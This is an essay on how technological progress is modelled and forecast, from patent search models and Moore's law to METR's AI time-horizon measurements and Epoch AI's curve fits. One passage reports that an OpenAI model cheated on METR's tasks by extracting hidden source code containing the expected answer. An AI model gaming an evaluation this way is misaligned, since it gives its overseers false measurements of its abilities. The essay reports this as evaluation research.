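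A steady flow of patents produces steady percentage growth only if the average patent improves technology by the same percentage, however good the technology already is. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, showed that this requires the productivity of the techniques researchers try to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a technique's productivity exceeds x is proportional to x^(−β). A technique that beats the record then has the same chance of beating it by at least 10% whether the record is low or high. The productivity of the best technique grows at the growth rate of the total number of techniques tried, divided by β. If that total grows by 4% a year and β is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year.

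In Kortum's model, researchers can't choose which product to work on. Kortum calls this a strong assumption, made to keep the model manageable, and notes that a real researcher might prefer products on which there has been little progress.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asks whether such a specific distribution is necessary. He proves that, for almost any distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the record, multiplied by the number of draws so far, settles into a stable pattern with an average of 1. After a million draws, that chance is around one in a million. How far the record has risen depends on how quickly high values become rare. With a Pareto distribution, the record grows exponentially if the number of draws does. With thinner-tailed distributions, such as the exponential or normal, the number of draws has to grow much faster than exponentially to produce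 exponential growth in the record.

Jones gets this faster growth from combinations of ingredients, or recipes. If the number of ingredients grows by 2%, from 100 to 102, the number of possible recipes quadruples. The same growth from 1,000 to 1,020 multiplies the number of recipes by about a million. When the number of recipes grows this fast, a thin-tailed distribution is enough for steady exponential progress.

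Jones's model has a serious problem as an account of blind trial. Its researchers learn how good every recipe is, but a hundred ingredients make about 10^30 recipes, far too many to test one at a time. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who wondered whether most combinations were like chicken ice cream. A cook who rejects chicken ice cream without tasting it is using foresight. If real researchers have covered anything like the number of combinations in the model, they must have rejected nearly all of them in this way.

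Progress can also be steady without growth in the number of attempts, if the distribution they draw from improves. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search through a given distribution, which basic research shifts. In this model, if the amount of both kinds of research stays constant, technology settles into a steady rate of change set by the progress of basic knowledge.

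Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, also derive exponential improvement from ideas that inventors deliberately carry over from one field to another. One of their examples is the Wright brothers, who compared flying to riding a bicycle, where the rider has to balance constantly. This led them to the problem of control, which many of their rivals hadn't noticed, and they borrowed a solution from the way birds adjust their wing tips. In Basnet and Magee's model, differences in how strongly components interact help explain why some fields improve by 3% a year and others by 65%.

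Exponential progress can come from random trials, if their number grows fast enough, or from inventors who see useful analogies. The curve alone doesn't show which was the cause, but records of how much effort went in can help distinguish them.

### The effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. It held for nearly half a century. In Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the steady line becomes the result of two trends that nearly cancel:

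growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided the total by the wage of a highly educated worker, so that a rise in salaries wouldn't look like a rise in effort. This measure grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate of transistor counts hardly changed, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

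Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the rise range from eightfold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they count as research on chips. For Intel alone the rise was 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. If their records miss companies that have since disappeared, these estimates are too high. They looked for such companies, and the omissions would have to be very large to account for the whole of an 18-fold rise.

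Crops show much the same pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research aimed at raising those yields grew between threefold and more than 25-fold from 1969, depending on the crop and the measure. In both cases, no one could have told from the output alone how much more effort was going into keeping it rising.

Whether ideas have become harder to find is disputed. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* relies on a 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. They found that the average firm's patents per dollar of research had not fallen since 1977, and that its breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. Perhaps researchers are as inventive as ever, but markets have become worse at using their inventions. For example, new seeds can't raise crop yields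 if farmers don't buy them.

This is a fair objection to the study's title, and Bloom and colleagues themselves say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been more accurate. The objection seems weaker for chips, since transistor counts describe the chips that companies made. Clancy reviewed the debate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable agreement that the data show a constant research effort doesn't keep progress constant on measures like these.

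The effort figures also allow a rough test of the simplest kind of blind search, in which chip designs are blind draws from a fixed Pareto distribution. If the total number of draws had risen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, as research effort did, there would have been only about three records in those 43 years, because the natural logarithm of 18 is 2.9. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period. To produce the whole rise with so few records, half of all records would have had to be at least 36 times the previous one.

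Real chips improved in much smaller steps. The mismatch would be smaller if each researcher could try many more designs as computers got faster, or if a chip had many parts that improved separately, so that the leaps averaged out. It would disappear if engineers started from the previous chip, or if new knowledge made good designs more common. Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that engineers tried designs blindly from scratch, but they could still have blindly refined the best existing chip.

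### Forecasting without the causes

Someone who knew none of this could still have forecast chip costs fairly well. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, polystyrene, milk and beer. They treated the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock.

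To make a forecast, they took the average change over the last m years and assumed that it would continue for the next τ years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks keep arriving and their effects accumulate. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and the mistake repeats itself every year. Together these give

variance of forecast error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from the mistaken drift. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five past changes, they add up to 20 + 80, or 100. With 16 past changes the total is 20 + 25, or 45. A longer history helps a great deal with distant forecasts, but no amount of history removes the first term.

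Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year over the 33 years up to 2013, with a K of 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, was about 18% of the 2013 price. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 for the error on the logarithmic scale, which implies a chance of just over 1% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Farmer and Lafond put the chance at about 5%, because in their data a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind, which makes large errors more likely.

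They found the streaks when they tested the method. For each technology, they pretended to be in some past year and used only the previous five changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as they should have been if each year's shock were independent of the last. Allowing for streaks made the predicted errors match the actual ones more closely. On forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than expected, although there are few data for such long horizons.

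The test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving. Farmer and Lafond report that their main results weren't sensitive to which data they included, but their conclusions apply most safely to technologies whose improvement lasted.

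With that reservation, the study is good evidence that extrapolation can work without a theory of what drives the trend. It was also a harder test than a chart of record AI scores, since yearly costs can rise as well as fall. But the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest random shocks, so extrapolations of rapid trends usually have wide errors.

### Time and experience in wartime factories

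Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, would give forecasts similar to those based on time alone for most technologies, since their production usually grows exponentially. Cumulative production then grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, so researchers can't determine statistically whether costs fell because companies had built more or because time had passed and technology in general had advanced.

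Falling costs can also cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience has no effect on costs, which fall by 5% a year because of discoveries made elsewhere. Demand would grow by 5% a year at constant prices, and the falling price adds another 5%, so production grows by about 10% a year. Cost then falls by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production, which looks like a strong case of learning by doing. A government might subsidise production to speed up that learning, but the subsidy would not make costs fall any faster.

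During the Second World War, American weapons production shot up, levelled off and then often fell, instead of rising steadily with time. Factories made weapons because the armed forces needed them, and price mattered much less than it would to buyers in peacetime. Ford's output of one armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

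Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this to estimate the two effects separately. They had monthly figures on labour for 152 products or factories, early and late costs for 523 products, and price indices for branches of the War Department. They fitted

change in log cost = a + b × change in log experience

where experience means cumulative production, a is the change that would occur each month anyway, and b is the effect of experience. In the labour data, the cost per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month. Of this, 2.2 percentage points, or a third, went with the passage of time. Experience grew by about 20% a month, and with b at −0.22 it accounted for the other 4.4 points. In the other two datasets, time accounted for 60% and 54% of the fall. Lafond and colleagues conclude that the two mattered about equally.

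The result is less firm for the price indices than for the labour data. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on prices disappeared, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out the original figure. They also had to guess how much factories produced before the war, and other reasonable guesses raised the share due to time to as much as 70%.

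"Experience" and "time" each stand for whatever changes along with them. More production may bring practised workers, better machines or more research, and the study can't separate these. The same problem arose in earlier work on Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. An analysis from 1965 attributed the rapid fall in labour per ship to learning. In 2001 Peter Thompson, with better data on equipment, found that much of that fall had come from additional machinery.

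The experiment at least shows that costs depend on how much people produce, not only on the passage of time. If production grows more slowly than before, a forecast that extends the old cost trend will probably be too optimistic.

### Forecasts that people try to meet

Effort may also depend on the forecast, which can then help to make itself true. Bloom and colleagues mention that research programmes often treated the doubling of transistor density as a target. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry also published roadmaps of what future generations of chips would require, and when. A shared date is useful because a new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at about the same time. A company that expects everyone else to be ready in two years has good reason to be ready too, but it might wait if it expects them to take four.

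Something similar may be happening with METR's time-horizon chart. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that investors were studying it for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or fading, and that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the line rising. If that is right, the rising line attracts investment, which pays for the larger training runs that keep it rising.

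The effect is plausible, but these accounts don't test it. Bloom and colleagues mention the target in passing, then measure research effort. The Indian Express describes the chart's influence but doesn't compare what companies spent with what they would have spent had METR not published it. Companies had other reasons to buy chips, such as growing demand for their products.

It is also doubtful that forecasts cause most of the steady progress. Moore at first expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, but the rate that lasted was one doubling every two years, so the trend at least partly shaped the forecast. Many of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data also became steadily cheaper, although their makers had no famous law to follow.

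One possible test of whether companies steer towards a published line is to see what happens after a bad year. If they do, falling behind should prompt extra effort, and the series should return to the line. In a random walk it doesn't return, because a setback lowers the expected level in every later year. Farmer and Lafond compared the two patterns across the technologies they studied and found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. For transistor costs, they estimated a slight tendency for one bad year to follow another, which is the opposite of what steering would produce. This is weak evidence against a self-fulfilling Moore's law, because the series covers only 38 years and the industry's target was density, not cost.

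Better evidence would come from a forecast that changed for reasons unrelated to the technology. Suppose METR found a mistake in its tasks and corrected a horizon it had published months earlier. If companies that had relied on the wrong figure spent more than similar companies that had ignored it, the difference would be due to the forecast rather than to any real advance. Researchers would still have to show that the extra money improved the models. Company records could also help if they showed managers raising a research budget because they had fallen behind the forecast.

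Even proof that a target affected progress would leave open how the researchers searched. A target gives people a reason to try harder and a date to aim for, but it doesn't show which design will work. The chip industry clearly had a purpose, and paid for 18 times as much research to keep its doublings coming. It could have spent the same total on well-chosen experiments or on 18 times as many blind ones. The share of attempts that succeed would differ between the two, because researchers with foresight should do better than random choice from the same list of things to try.

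## Curves fitted to AI capability scores

AI has a much shorter record than aircraft or computer chips. METR's and Epoch AI's series cover a few years and a few dozen leading models, and people have fitted straight lines, accelerating curves and flattening curves to them. More data may not settle which curve is right, because the time horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. The strongest models now succeed on most of METR's tasks.

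### New tasks, steeper line

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set of tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. On the old set, it had doubled every 165 days.

The two trends cover mostly the same AI models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The slope therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite, even when all of them are reasonable choices.

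METR's trend also depends on how long the tasks are supposed to take people. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten, which is a reason to doubt the figures. Random errors like this have little effect on a trend that covers a 10,000-fold range of task lengths. But METR acknowledges that the apparent speed-up in 2025 could be wrong if the estimates for long tasks are all too high or all too low.

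In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its calculation (METR, 2026). The program that fitted each model's success curve had penalised steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used the October 2026 version of METR's data file, puts the corrected doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158.

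### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and the data can't show where a model's success rate drops unless the suite includes tasks the model usually fails.

Small choices then have large effects on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. When METR used only the tasks it keeps private, the estimate was seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of the other reasonable changes METR tried also lowered the estimate, though the results stayed within the published interval.

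The original suite had a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in that suite were between one and four hours long, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place.

In spring 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The calculated value was 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

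METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours by counting the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours by discarding them, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of OpenAI's other test results and partly because of the long-term trend. Using the trend this way is sensible, but the resulting judgement can't count as further evidence for the trend.

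*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, from November 2026, which use a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer and more open-ended work than before. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days, within the earlier interval of 104 to 158 days.

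The time horizon has clearly kept growing, at least as fast as the doubling every seven months reported in the original paper. Errors of a factor of two in individual horizons hardly affect the slope since 2019 but could easily change the slope over the last year. The series is therefore much better evidence of long-run growth than of any recent change in speed.

### Did progress speed up?

The earlier of Epoch AI's two analyses of the question used 17 record scores on the ECI and compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was April 2024, when the pace rose from about eight points a year to about 15. Epoch AI calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break, which would raise a reader's probability of a break from 50% to 85%. The date is much less certain than the break itself, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

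A speed-up might be a switch from one straight line to a steeper one, or the pace might have been rising gradually all along. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

One of the eight curves was a single straight line. Another gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate line from other models. A third could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerated smoothly. They ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

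A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit past data better, whether or not it predicts later data well. Epoch AI avoided this problem with expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far the curve missed the scores of the following six months, which weren't used in the fit. Then it added one more observation, fitted the curve again and repeated the test until the data ran out.

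The result could also depend on which models count. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between one record and the next

The last of these reduces a distortion in the third. Suppose a company's research improves by a steady one point a month. If it releases a model once a year, its best public model is on average six months old and six points behind the research. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The public scores gain an extra 5.5 points during the switch, which looks like faster progress although the research hasn't sped up. Drawing a line between records removes most of this effect. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same with all four methods.

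On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent training hasn't focused on. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a modest change.

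This is good evidence that programming and mathematics scores rose faster after 2024 than before. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the rise, because several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well as the separate lines did. The shape matters a great deal for forecasts. If reasoning models moved AI onto a steeper line, progress should continue at the new pace, but if the pace is still rising, each year should bring more progress than the last.

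### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve rises fastest on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth in the horizon was already slowing when they published in February 2026.

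Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of ten minutes instead of two seconds would add less to the total error than being 10% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own.

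Later results show that the simple sigmoid was wrong. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, around June 2025, when models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so horizons should level off a little above three hours. On the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the ceiling would be about five hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon starts at 8.5 hours, and later models can do a week's work.

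Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" stands for the abilities a model has without reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't use it. Each component follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the components multiply, a new one can sustain growth as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore come entirely from technologies whose individual contributions level off.

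They estimate that the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning component would reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's old seven-month trend until about July 2026, when that trend is at roughly four or five hours, and then flattens. The reasoning component can at most double after its inflection point, and the base component should have little growth left, so the plateau should be around ten hours.

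On present evidence, the plateau the model predicted for 2026 hasn't happened. Claude Mythos Preview's wide interval is barely consistent with such a plateau, but a horizon of a working week is not. The new task set makes the comparison less exact, though probably not by a factor of four.

The general idea survives because anyone can explain continued growth by adding a third component, but this also makes it hard to test. With no limit on the number of components, the idea can fit any past rise, and it predicts a slowdown only if we know when the next component will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave the likelihood of another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning to people who know the technology. METR has a related objection to fitting a sigmoid at all. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the predicted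 ceiling.

### Two years ahead

Even for someone who is sure that growth will continue, the range of possible outcomes is wide. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the variance of a forecast's error, K² × (τ + τ²/m), gives an idea of how wide. K is the standard deviation of the shocks, m is the number of past steps used to make the forecast, and τ is the number of steps ahead being forecast.

Six OpenAI models were released on average three and a half months apart. On METR's original tasks, according to Epoch AI's data, the horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 39 for o1 and 91 for o3. On the newer tasks, it rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5 and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, then fell to 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4. The five steps, each measured within one version of the suite, are 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.05 doublings. A chart showing only record scores would have omitted the final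 drop.

The average step is 0.71 doublings, and K is 0.46. For seven steps, or about two years, the variance is 0.46² × (7 + 49/5), which comes to 3.6. The standard deviation is therefore 1.9 doublings, and a 95% interval extends about 3.7 doublings either way, a factor of 13. Starting from GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the forecasts are:

| Time ahead | Middle forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 9 hours | 5 to 19 hours |
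| 1 year | 32 hours | 7 to 148 hours |
| 2 years | 177 hours | 13 to 2,350 hours |

The middle forecast for spring 2028 is about a working month. The interval runs from less than two working days to more than a working year.

METR's interval for the doubling time, 104 to 158 days, gives a much narrower range of forecasts. Two years contain 7.0 doublings at the fast end and 4.6 at the slow end, so the highest forecast is about five times the lowest, compared with nearly 180 times in the table. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, and forecasting from it means assuming that the trend stays constant, without the accumulating shocks of a random walk.

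Some of the shocks are measurement errors, which don't accumulate, and this probably makes the interval in the table wider than it should be. But five steps are far too few to estimate K precisely, which has the opposite effect. As a rough check, the same formula gives a range of five to 44 hours for two steps ahead. GPT-6 Astra arrived about two steps later with a horizon of about a working week, near the top of that range.

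### The vertical axis

The shape of all these curves depends on the units of the vertical axis. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, the gains grow when measured in hours but stay constant when measured in doublings. On a scale where each doubling counts for less than the one before, the same results show a slowdown.

An advance can look much larger in hours than in doublings. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, the time horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12.0. That gain of 7.1 hours is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's entire horizon, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

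Ge and colleagues' inflection point has the same weakness, because it depends on the units. A sigmoid plotted in minutes has an inflection point, but its logarithm bends downwards throughout and has none. The acceleration Epoch AI reported also depends on the units. It appears in ECI points and in doublings of the time horizon, but it could disappear on a scale that gave later doublings less weight. ECI points are calculated by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape, which may not be true.

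Comparing two groups over the same range of scores avoids this problem, because a group that takes three months to get from one level to another is faster on any scale than a group that takes nine. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's reasoning models went from 135.2 (o1-preview) to 142.3 (o1) in three months. Among models without reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.1 in October 2024, and Kimi K2 reached only 140.4 nine months later. These four models are only an illustration, and their scores have sizeable errors. A full comparison of this kind would be stronger evidence of a speed-up than a bend in the record line.

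In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Under this assumption, going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a curve that could rise at varying rates, and fitted it to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

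Difficulty was almost flat for tasks of two to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, so a small improvement can raise its horizon tenfold. The new method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the old one on all 12 measures. It mostly changed the estimates for GPT-4-era models, moving some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals, and made almost no difference for the strongest models.

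Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, those scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore track ability on its tasks more accurately than it tracks the task lengths on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than today's could bring another flat or steep stretch, which a method that assumes a straight line would not detect. A change in the trend on longer tasks could then come from the tasks instead of the models.

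### Is human time a good unit?

The strongest argument for human time is that it means something outside the test. Employers already measure work in hours, while an ECI score of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know the index. Time also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one task twice as long as another. Human time also works reasonably well on METR's software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found it to be a good overall predictor of which tasks AI models will fail.

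But a task that takes people twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the ability. A person may solve an easy problem in minutes, need weeks for a harder one and never solve one beyond their reach. Human time then rises much faster than difficulty, and this alone would give a model that improved at a steady pace an exponential horizon. By the same reasoning, even faster growth would be unsurprising. A system that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, so METR thinks there is a good case that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

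The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's testers were skilled but new to each problem, and the best engineers would be faster. Averaging the testers' times differently would increase the task lengths by about 25% but leave the slope unchanged. Changing what counts as success can alter the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon based on how models compare with METR's human testers, and this horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's own.

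The time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen badly. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't correlate with a model's success. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of them useful, although the best models could by then complete a week's work on tasks with checkable answers.

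## Tests that developers train for and tests they do not

The gap between checkable and open-ended work is a clue to what developers have been working on. If they train for particular skills, scores on those skills should rise faster than scores on comparable tests that nobody trains for. If research instead improves AI in general, all the scores should rise at about the same rate.

To measure the effect of extra training in one field, we have to compare how fast models improve in that field and in others. Suppose general research doubles the time horizon twice a year in every field, and extra training adds a third doubling each year in programming alone. The effect of the extra training is then one doubling a year, whether models began better or worse at programming than at everything else. Comparing abilities at a single point in time can't isolate this effect, because models may be better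 at programming simply because it suits computers.

### Time horizons in other fields

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng made this kind of comparison using published scores on nine benchmarks and estimates of how long the tasks take people. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For those, Kwa and Cheng used the average steepness from METR's own tasks, where doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

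Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Computer use by sight had a much shorter horizon, but it doubled about as fast. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or only about two years at one doubling every four months.

Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months (about 50% growth a year). On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the horizon doubled every three months (16-fold growth a year).

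Excluding driving, levels differed by a factor of up to 100 but doubling times by a factor of only about three. This is weak evidence for general progress. General progress would produce roughly this pattern, but the comparison includes hardly any field that developers had ignored. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to train on, and Kwa and Cheng think researchers may tend to publish benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Tesla develops its driving system separately, so slow progress in driving is little evidence of how far gains in language models spread.

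Some skills have no meaningful time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. Epoch AI adds that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, but they failed more than half of a set of computer tasks that typically take people under two minutes.

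### General gains and aimed gains

Becker, a colleague of Kwa and Cheng, starts from the idea that AI skills are at very different levels but improve at similar speeds. Becker doesn't believe this literally, but guesses that even writing quality and research taste improve about as fast as other skills, doubling every three to seven months.

In Becker's account, some skills can still improve more than others because post-training adds to the general gains from pre-training. Making exercises for every kind of problem would cost too much, and what a model learns from one kind carries over only partly to others. The extra gains therefore go mainly to the skills that developers choose to train.

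Becker supposes that general progress doubles capability every six months, or twice a year. METR's latest doubling time of 110 days amounts to 3.3 doublings a year. Targeted training would then supply the other 1.3 doublings, or about 40% of the progress on METR's tasks. The six-month figure is hypothetical, so the 40% only illustrates what the account could imply.

Developers disclose some of the skills they train for. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's "targeted training for professional environments", which helps it produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. As companies train for more kinds of work, it becomes harder to find a skill that no developer has trained for. Developers may even have trained for video games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over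 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This could be general improvement, but a game has a clear winner, so a developer could easily have trained on it or on similar games.

If targeted training caused the faster growth in time horizons after 2024, progress on broader or less familiar tests should have sped up less. There are hints of this. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, though it had little data. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which stood out on METR's chart, was close to its expected place on the ECI.

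Becker offers luck and the growing resemblance between tests and training exercises as possible explanations, and also suggests that METR's harder tasks may happen to favour AI. Some, such as those in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, let the agent call a scoring function any number of times. The agent can then try many versions of a program and keep the best, even if it can't explain why that version works. Horizons would grow faster once models reached these tasks, even if progress elsewhere did not speed up.

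Becker's account covers what developers aim at and leaves open how they find improvements. A company could try to improve programming ability by blind trial or by careful design, and either would produce faster gains on programming tests than elsewhere. This difference can therefore show where selection was strongest, but not whether the search was directed.

### Choosing which scores to show

A few companies have been able to test several variants of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and pick the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that, in the most extreme case, one company tested 27 variants before it released a model that took second place. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard deviations of the measurement error above that variant's true level, but this gain is mostly a one-off.

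The same study found that some companies also received more data from the Arena, an advantage that could last longer. The two companies with the most data had each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received about 30% between them. Even limited additional Arena data could raise performance on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. Training on this data makes a model better at winning votes on the Arena, but may not make it better at much else.

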